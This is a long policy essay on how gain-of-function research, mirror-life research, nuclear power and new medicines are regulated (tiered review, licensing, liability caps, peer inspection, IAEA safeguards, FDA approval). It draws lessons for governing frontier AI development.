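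Two papers describing how to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets were dangerous to publish. Government advisers first asked the journals to leave out details, then changed their minds, and both papers appeared in 2012. Physicists had faced a similar problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard persuaded some journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Soviet physicists noticed that such papers were missing and took this as confirmation that atomic weapons were possible.

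In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the government stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review system. Agencies were to send a proposal to the health department for extra review if they "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

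The government's biosecurity advisers found that NIH referred hardly any proposals to that review and that privately funded work went largely unseen, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, from U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for tighter control. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the test left room for "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the health department does not consistently disclose how many projects involve these pathogens, so outsiders still can't easily check the numbers.

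Covid-19 made regulating this research more urgent, whatever the origin of the virus, which remains in dispute. The virus kills only a small fraction of the people it infects, and Zimmer and Mueller (2023) report that this strengthened critics' case for regulating research on more than the deadliest viruses. In May 2024 the White House announced a policy with this broader coverage, though it was narrower than a proposal from the year before. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of government policy, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but regretted that the public would learn so little about individual projects. Other experts, in an article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, called it the clearest set of rules in the world for such work and urged Congress to extend it to privately funded research.

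### US policy since May 2025

On May 5, 2025, as the 2024 policy was about to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research." He gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they took more than 14 months.

The resulting policy, dated July 20, 2026, replaced extra review of the riskiest research with a ban on funding it (United States Government, 2026). Agencies may not fund research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making an organism more harmful or transmissible, changing which species or tissues it infects, weakening the effect of vaccines, and reviving an extinct pathogen. A project that merely could produce such an outcome goes to a new independent review body, which should normally answer within 90 days.

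Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared to fall into neither. Anyone whose work unexpectedly falls into one of the categories must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

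In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch says the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's inconsistent text leaves room for both. It permits "potential" dangerous research after review, but defines the required safety plan as one that does not allow for potential dangerous research. It prohibits the most dangerous category outright, but a footnote calls for weighing the value of medical countermeasures against the harm. It also sets two deadlines for the agencies' detailed guidance, 120 days (November 2026) in one place and 180 days (January 2027) in another.

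The health department argues that the United States can keep developing vaccines and treatments while ending the riskiest work. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology replies that the categories are so broad that the ban will hamper the response to future outbreaks. The society would rather see money go into safer facilities and training. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told Reardon that she thought the aim was to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease.

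Some of the harm to research is already visible. Forty projects that officials paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd focus for a policy about pandemics. Nobody can say whether the pauses have prevented an accident.

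NIH is also replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, would extend them beyond engineered organisms to natural pathogens and toxins, and would remove paperwork for low-risk work. It would cover all such research at any institution that takes NIH money, including projects NIH doesn't fund.

### Why tiers worked better the first time

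In most recombinant DNA experiments, the danger was an unwanted side effect. A biologist who wanted to study an insulin gene did not need the bacterium carrying it to survive outdoors, so weakening the bacterium interfered little with the research. In gain-of-function research, scientists often want to study the dangerous property itself. They can sometimes use a harmless substitute, but otherwise they have to rely on the laboratory and its staff to contain the pathogen, and these safeguards cannot contain the knowledge once it is published.

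People can also learn less from a good safety record in research that enhances dangerous pathogens than in recombinant DNA research. As a rule of thumb, if laboratories have worked for *n* laboratory-years without an accident, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk per laboratory is below about 3/*n*. That limit is 0.03 per cent after 10,000 laboratory-years, but 6 per cent after 50, which is far too high if an accident could start a pandemic. Reassuring evidence about recombinant DNA accumulated quickly because so many laboratories used it, but only a few groups enhance dangerous pathogens.

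Classification is also harder than it was in 1976, when a researcher could look up the source of the DNA. Today's rules depend on predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has done. Returning to lists of named organisms would make the rules easier to apply, but the lists would omit any danger that officials did not foresee. The 2026 policy deliberately abandons lists, which is partly why it is vague.

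### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that chemists can make the opposite forms, which may lead to new medicines.

A whole organism built from mirror molecules would be far more worrying. Immune systems, and many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might spread with little to stop it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, asked that nobody create a mirror organism and that funders not pay for attempts. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue.

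A ban on mirror organisms would sacrifice unusually little. Nobody has made a mirror organism, so no industry depends on one, and chemists can make mirror molecules without one. With so little benefit to lose and so much possible harm, even a small chance of disaster justifies the ban.

Deciding which research to restrict is harder. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would help chemists make mirror drugs in quantity, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists pressing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions, while others think it is too early to legislate.

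A footnote in the July 2026 policy lists the creation of mirror organisms among the work that US agencies may not fund. No government had banned it by law at that point. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. A reliable test would make a ban easier to enforce, because inspectors need to be able to recognise mirror organisms.

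### Lessons for AI development

AI companies have borrowed the idea of hazard tiers. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, loosely modelled the "AI Safety Levels" in its safety policy on biosafety levels. Legislators who sort models by training compute follow the 1976 approach, while sorting them by capability is closer to the 2026 pathogen policy, which depends on predictions.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, which is similar to weakening the bacterium. The model should lose little usefulness if the material has few other uses. This would not have helped in the PHP case, where attackers and defenders needed the same skill. Cybersecurity may therefore have more in common with gain-of-function research than with the early work on recombinant DNA.

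Control through funding carries over least well to AI. NIH could enforce its guidelines easily because it paid for so much of the work, whereas private investors pay for much of frontier AI. Even for pathogens, the government acknowledges that it needs a new law to stop all privately funded work. A government that buys AI services could follow NIH's draft by requiring a supplier to apply safety rules to all its models, including those it sells to others. But a large AI company can turn down a government contract more easily than a university can give up its NIH grants. Voluntary delays by AI companies have the same weakness as the 1974 moratorium, and competition makes them harder to sustain.

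The 2026 policy regulates AI lightly. It does not prohibit purely computational biology, including designing new organisms on a computer, unless the work involves foreign parties on a US list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor the field.

NIH was able to relax its guidelines within a few years partly because it did not need Congress to change them, and an AI regulator would benefit from the same freedom. But the E. coli strain K-12 was much the same in 1982 as in 1976, so evidence about its safety stayed valid. A good record with one AI model is weaker evidence about a more capable successor, so an AI regulator would need to be able to tighten its rules as quickly as it loosened them.

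## Nuclear energy: licensing, limited liability and inspection

The National Institutes of Health could govern much of genetic engineering through its grants, but private companies were to own most American nuclear reactors, so Congress made it illegal to build or run one without a licence. It also capped what the owners would owe after an accident. The United States offered to share the technology with other countries if they accepted inspection. People have since proposed versions of all three for AI.

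### How a reactor wins its licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors and gave one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the conflicting jobs of promoting and regulating them. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own reactor scientists testified that its standards for emergency cooling, the last defence against a melting core, rested on weak evidence. Congress voted in 1974 to split the commission. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

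Under the older licensing process, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for both at once, often with a design that the NRC has already certified. The company submits a safety analysis showing how the plant would survive a set of accidents, such as a break in its largest cooling pipe. NRC staff question the analysis, sometimes for years, and study the environmental effects separately. The independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives its own opinion. People who live nearby can demand a hearing if they identify a specific flaw in the application. The licence to run the plant lasts 40 years, and the company can apply to extend it by 20 years at a time.

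The owner must also meet two legal standards for radiation. The first limits the yearly dose to 5 rem for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. (Natural sources give the average American about 0.3 rem.) The second requires owners to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, even when they are already below the limit. Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* traces ALARA to the 1960s and to the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every extra dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size.

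Applying the word "reasonably" requires comparing costs and benefits. NRC guidance values a statistical life at $9 million and puts the added risk of death or serious illness at about 5.8 in 10,000 per rem, so sparing one person one rem of exposure is worth about $5,200. A shield that spared 20 workers half a rem each would be worth $52,000. By that measure, an owner should install the shield if it costs $30,000 and can refuse if it costs $200,000.

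### Did regulation price nuclear power out?

Critics of ALARA say that regulation made nuclear power expensive and kept it expensive, because ALARA has no natural stopping point. If reactors become cheaper to run than coal plants, their owners can afford more safety, and regulators can call the extra spending reasonable until their cost advantage is gone.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus tested part of this claim in a 2016 article in Energy Policy. They collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all reactors ever built, and measured cost per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, excluding interest. For American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the cost rose from $600–$900 to $1,800–$2,500. Those still under construction when the accident happened cost between $1,800 and $11,000. In South Korea,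 costs fell by about half between 1971 and 2008.

So costs were climbing steeply before the accident that supposedly provoked the heaviest regulation. Regulators may still have contributed to the rise, because they were already adding requirements in the early 1970s, often for plants that were half built. But the Korean record suggests that a country can license reactors and still make them cheaper, especially if one utility builds the same design repeatedly. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in a published reply that nobody had audited the Korean figures and that leaving out interest hides much of the cost of delay. Korean investigators also found in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, so some of the savings may have come from poor checking.

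In a 2020 article in Joule, Eash-Gates and co-authors examined why nuclear plants became more expensive to build in the United States. They found that later plants of a standard design cost more than the first one, the reverse of what happens in most industries. "Soft" costs such as engineering and the supervision of labour accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. At recent plants, labour productivity was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected. The study can't determine regulation's exact share of the increase, because some of the soft costs may come from supervisors doing paperwork that inspectors demand.

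The NRC took about four years to license the newest American reactors, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and approved them in February 2012. The builders finished them in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and the cost rose from roughly $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Regulation has made American reactors more expensive, but poor construction management has probably raised costs at least as much, and faster licensing would not fix that.

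Whatever made reactors expensive, people burned other fuels instead. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They multiplied the electricity reactors had produced by the death rate of the fossil fuels that would have replaced it, using about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. The total is rough, because it assumes that fossil fuels would have filled the whole gap and that pollution is equally deadly everywhere. But coal's death rate is about 400 times that of nuclear power, so even large errors would leave the ranking unchanged.

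Germany offers a more direct test, because its government shut almost half the country's reactors soon after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data to predict how each German power station would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They attributed about 1,100 extra deaths a year to the resulting pollution in their 2019 draft, and put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year in the version published in 2022. The shutdown was a wrongful refusal on a large scale. Deaths from ordinary coal smoke don't prompt public inquiries, which may be why regulators and voters give them less weight than a possible accident.

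### The overhaul since 2024

Congress responded to complaints about slow licensing with the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says the act calls for more efficient licensing and regulation. The law reduced fees for companies applying to build advanced reactors. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear power.

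President Trump went further on May 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14300. It gave the NRC nine months to propose revised rules and 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to complete them, according to the agency's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In March 2026, officials still said they were on schedule, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, they had scheduled the most important rules for January and February 2027, as Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, that some would come even later.

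Most of what the NRC finished before the deadline concerns procedure:

- Applicants may use test data from military and Energy Department demonstration reactors, as long as they explain how the commercial plant differs (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)).
- Hearings will start as soon as the agency accepts that an objection deserves one, instead of after the staff finish their review. Most should end within about a year, and the simplest in six months (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)).
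- The independent advisory committee will concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

The NRC also reports some quick decisions, including the first restart of a plant that had begun decommissioning and a licence renewal that took under 12 months, a record. Both plants were decades old, so these decisions are weak evidence of how the agency will handle an unfamiliar design.

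The proposed end of ALARA has caused the sharpest argument. The president's order said that ALARA and the linear no-threshold model "lack sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep its dose limits and replace ALARA with what McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, calls a graded approach, in which owners must do more as doses approach the limit. Nieh says this removes ambiguity without lowering the standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) argues that the agency gave in to political pressure while confirming the science behind the old rule. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes that, although the agency would keep its dose limits, it also proposed higher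 limits for the radioactive material that plants discharge. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it*, take a middle position and point out that the law and politics have changed far more than the science.

Both camps may be overestimating the stakes. The NRC expects the change to save industry, including hospitals and laboratories, only about $9.5 million a year, according to *NRC is (sort of) getting rid of "as low as reasonably achievable" standard*. Even if all of that went to power plants, each reactor would save about $100,000 a year. Savings that small are hard to reconcile with the theory that ALARA priced nuclear power out of the market, although companies designing new reactors could gain more than companies running old ones.

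The larger question is whether the NRC can still refuse a licence that the government wants it to grant. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September that Trump's orders had compromised the agency's independence, partly because it must now send its rules to the White House for approval. Nieh rejected this in his interview with Murphy, saying that the NRC still makes its own decisions and would take longer than its 18-month target if safety required it. The dispute resembles the one that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. The NRC's handling of its first difficult application will be better evidence of its independence than either side's statements.

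A licensing system for AI would face a tighter schedule. Eighteen months is a short time to license a plant that may run for 60 years, but an AI developer could release several newer models in those 18 months. NRC staff also know which physical failures to look for in a reactor, while no equivalent list of failures exists for a general-purpose model.

### Who pays after an accident

In the 1950s insurers would not cover the worst possible reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without that cover. Congress resolved this with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it extended in 2024 to the end of 2065. The money for victims now comes in layers.

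| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of every large reactor in the country, after the accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, in instalments of at most $25 million a year, plus up to 5 per cent for claims and legal costs |
| Beyond the cap | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount |

With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the first two layers total roughly $16 billion. If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and the reactor owners would pay the remaining $9.5 billion over four years, or $100 million per reactor. After a serious release of radiation, victims don't have to prove negligence. So far the scheme has hardly been tested. Three Mile Island, the worst American accident, cost the insurers about $71 million.

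Opponents call the cap a subsidy, because an owner pays nothing towards damage above it. That damage can be large, since the Japanese government in 2023 put compensation for Fukushima at over 9 trillion yen, around $60 billion. The world has had two accidents of the costliest kind, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years. If an American reactor had the same one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected loss above the cap, a rough measure of the subsidy, would be $84 billion ÷ 10,000, or $8.4 million a year. This is about a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour the reactor sells. If the risk were a hundred times smaller, as many American engineers would estimate, the subsidy would be negligible. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, concluded in 2008 that the subsidy was probably below 1 per cent of the cost of nuclear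 electricity.

Defenders add that few owners could pay $16 billion on their own. Shavell's analysis of liability implies that removing the cap would not make a bankrupt company pay more. Price-Anderson gives victims more money than they could collect from most single owners by also charging the owner's competitors.

### Operators who watch one another

This arrangement gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. The Three Mile Island accident strengthened that reason, because owners feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them. Within nine months they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies, inspect and grade every plant about once every two years. Chief executives hear the grades in front of their peers. The plant owners' mutual insurer requires INPO membership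 and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes how this worked at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after finding operators asleep in the control room. INPO, which had criticised the plant's management for years without success, then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees thought peer pressure was effective partly because the NRC could shut a plant down.

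American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, along with new owners who bought badly run plants. But INPO also missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. INPO keeps its grades secret to encourage candour, so outsiders can't easily tell how often it fails.

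### Could insurers police AI developers?

Insurance often makes people less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers do enough inspecting, pricing and safety research to outweigh this effect. First, something must already be distorting the policyholder's incentives, such as too few assets to pay for the harm or a race against competitors, so that insurers have something to correct. Insurance is therefore more useful for catastrophes that strike outsiders than for products that injure their own buyers, who can punish the maker by leaving. Second, insurers must be able and willing to watch the policyholder closely, which depends on the kind of risk and the structure of the insurance market.

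Trout finds several such distortions among frontier AI developers. They are racing for market share, and each pays the full cost of safety research that its rivals can also use. Many have confident founders, and a single disaster could damage the reputation of them all. Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI safer, but that the market will not produce the right kind unaided. A broad requirement to buy ordinary cover could do little good. Governments should instead require the few largest developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably through one specialised mutual. They should not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owns, because that insurer would have little reason to be strict. Clear rules that assign liability regardless of fault would also help.

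Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from such a market, though it did not fund the paper. The proposal follows the nuclear precedent closely, and its main difficulty is scale. Raising $15 billion takes $158 million from each of 95 reactors, but it would take $3 billion from each of five AI developers. After a reactor accident, the owners of the other reactors can still pay, whereas AI developers who use similar methods might all discover the same flaw at the same time. Insurers would also have to set prices without any record of AI catastrophes. Sceptics whom Trout cites point out that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or settled for superficial checks. The nuclear mutual had INPO's engineers to tell it which plants were badly run, and an AI mutual would need equally good testers before its premiums could reflect risk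 well.

### The bargain behind inspection

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, a programme known as Atoms for Peace. This led to the creation in 1957 of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they don't turn it into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and can expect help with it. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament, though many other members think they have neglected this.

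Sharing nuclear technology had drawbacks. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a research reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful use. But if countries had refused to share the technology, other governments would have had less reason to let inspectors in.

Inspectors work much like auditors. They define a "significant quantity" of each material, the approximate amount from which a country could make a first bomb, allowing for waste. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. They then check each plant's books against what is physically there:

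material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel starts with 200 kg, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg, which should leave 210 kg. If inspectors measure 207 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. That is less than 8 kg, the amount the IAEA considers might be enough for a bomb, but it does not rule out a larger theft, because nobody can measure plutonium in pipes and tanks exactly. The IAEA expects an error of around 1 per cent at such plants, or a standard deviation of about 8 kg in this case. To keep the false alarm rate to 5 per cent or less, inspectors must ignore any gap below about 13 kg. A thief who took a full 8 kg would then have roughly a one-in-four chance of setting off the alarm.

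To catch such a theft 95 per cent of the time, inspectors need an error below about 2.4 kg, so they would have to take stock after every 240 kg or so. They also use cameras and seals to make up for gaps in the accounting. Large plants are still difficult to audit. In 2003 Japan admitted that its reprocessing plant at Tokai was 206 kg short after 25 years of operation, enough for 25 bombs. Officials later accounted for most of the shortfall with better estimates of what had gone into waste, and nobody found evidence of theft.

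### What inspectors missed in Iraq and lost in Iran

An audit can only cover material that inspectors know about. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly checked the material Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting, in buildings its inspectors had no right to enter.

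The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further, voluntary agreement. A country that adopts it must report much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors may visit undeclared locations at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 countries have brought it into force. Iran applied it for a few years and stopped in February 2021.

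Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, although Iran would have to enrich it further for a typical weapon. In July, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. By early 2026 inspectors had returned to several undamaged facilities but not to the bombed enrichment sites, and could not verify how much of the enriched uranium remained or where it was.

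Inspection gives other governments warning, but they have to decide how to respond. Iran's case supports both sceptics and supporters of inspection. Sceptics can say that Iran came close to a bomb while inspectors watched, and that the inspectors could do nothing when Iran shut them out. Supporters can answer that the world knew the size of Iran's stockpile to the kilogram only because of the inspectors.

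### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a counterpart of the IAEA with the authority to inspect any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found many similar proposals. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", copies Eisenhower's bargain. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stay out.

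The argument for such an agency is that inspectors could monitor the hardware. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which they could count much as nuclear inspectors count fuel rods, and data centres that use as much power as a town are hard to hide. Few companies can afford such data centres, so the agency could begin with a short list of sites. The bargain might also appeal to countries that can't build frontier models and fear that others will keep the benefits.

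The case against inspecting AI this way is that models are software, so the books would still balance after someone had copied one. Inspectors also can't rely on a fixed significant quantity, as they can with plutonium, because the amount needed for a bomb has hardly changed since 1945. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that needs 64 large data centres today would need one in four years. The critics Hatz cites add that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development and that governments disagree about how dangerous it is.

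In 1946 the United States offered, under the Baruch Plan, to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, conclude that the Soviet Union refused because the plan looked like a way to preserve American dominance. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. Even then, the Additional Protocol came 27 years after the treaty entered into force. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will make a similar agreement on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

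Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite these differences, because we can also learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The nuclear record supports a narrow agency over a broad one. Inspectors could plausibly check who is training the largest models and whether they follow agreed precautions, provided they are also allowed to look for undeclared data centres. They could do much less about a model that has already been published or stolen, so the strictest checks would have to come before training ends.

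## Medicines: approval before sale

Most of the checking on a medicine has to happen before anyone buys it, because millions of people take it, whereas nuclear inspectors can visit a few hundred sites. In the United States, no company may sell a new medicine until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and works. This is about the strictest rule short of a ban, and economists have been trying to measure its cost for more than fifty years.

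### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Before 1962, American drug companies had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked, and the FDA had at most 180 days to block it. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on companies that charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value, but reform might well have failed without thalidomide.

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women also took it for nausea. It harmed about 10,000 children before birth, many of whom had missing or shortened limbs. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence, and its application for approval was still pending when the German company withdrew the drug in November 1961. The Cato Institute (2024), a think tank critical of the FDA, points out that the agency had not rejected thalidomide and might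 eventually have approved it.

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. They required proof that a drug works, abolished the FDA's deadline and gave the agency control over trials on people. Proof of effectiveness was the biggest change, though the problem with thalidomide had been its safety. The control over trials addressed the thalidomide case more directly, since the manufacturer had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for loosely supervised experiments.

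### From laboratory to pharmacy

A company first tests a drug on cells and animals. It then sends the FDA a plan for human trials, and the agency has 30 days to object. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In Phase II, they look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients.

Phase III usually involves hundreds or thousands of patients, randomly assigned to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo. The company must name in advance the trial's main endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the drug succeeded, such as the share of patients alive after two years. FDA staff then reanalyse the data and inspect the factory, normally within a year.

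Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023.

| Stage | Share that succeed | Left from 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55% | 72 |
| Regulator's review | 92% | 67 |

Of the 933 drugs that fail, only about six fail at the FDA's review. This figure understates the FDA's influence, because companies abandon drugs they expect it to refuse. But many of the 933 did not work or were too toxic, and without the rule patients would have paid to take some of them.

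### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that companies introduced 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted a model to the years before the 1962 law, using growth in prescriptions and in spending on doctors. The model predicted about 41 a year for the later period, so Peltzman blamed the law for the entire fall.

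The missing drugs would have been little loss if they were useless, so Peltzman checked whether they were in several ways, including with the American Medical Association's published evaluations. On a deliberately harsh reading, 8 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 lacked proof that they worked, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman thought this difference could be due to chance and that little money had been wasted on bad drugs anyway. The net effect on patients was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on medicines.

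The number of new drugs clearly fell, but the cause is less certain. The model uses 15 yearly observations and cannot separate the law's effect from that of anything else that changed in 1962, including the caution that thalidomide would have caused anyway. A drop in unproven drugs from 10 per cent to 2 per cent is also roughly what the law's supporters wanted. Most importantly, the article leaves out any gain in safety, and preventing another thalidomide disaster would be worth a great deal.

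The number of new drugs introduced in the United States fell from 1.13 times the British number in 1960–61 to 0.52 times in 1966–71. That is a fall of 54 per cent relative to Britain, smaller than the 66 per cent that Peltzman's model implies for the same years. Peltzman replied that the American law had held back British drugs too, because their makers also hoped to sell them in the United States.

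The American delay, which the pharmacologist William Wardell called the "drug lag", harmed patients waiting for useful drugs but protected patients from some bad ones. Practolol, a heart drug that British doctors prescribed from 1970, damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and the FDA never approved it. Medical devices show the same pattern. According to AHA Health Tech's *Federal Regulations as Accelerators*, Europeans had earlier access to a life-saving heart valve that doctors insert through a blood vessel, while other promising heart devices turned out to be useless or harmful.

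In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deadlines. Typical approval times fell from nearly two years to about one. Philipson and co-authors estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Also in 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but the finding held after a correction. The studies suggest that hiring reviewers was worthwhile, but that hard deadlines may have reduced the benefit.

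The US lag behind Europe has since reversed, and between 2001 and 2010 most drugs approved in both places reached Americans first. Speed can still matter, and *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the fast approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### How much proof is enough

A trial can make a useless drug look good by luck, or a useful one look bad. The usual standard lets a useless drug pass a trial 2.5 per cent of the time, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what this rate should be for 25 leading causes of death, and Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a later version.

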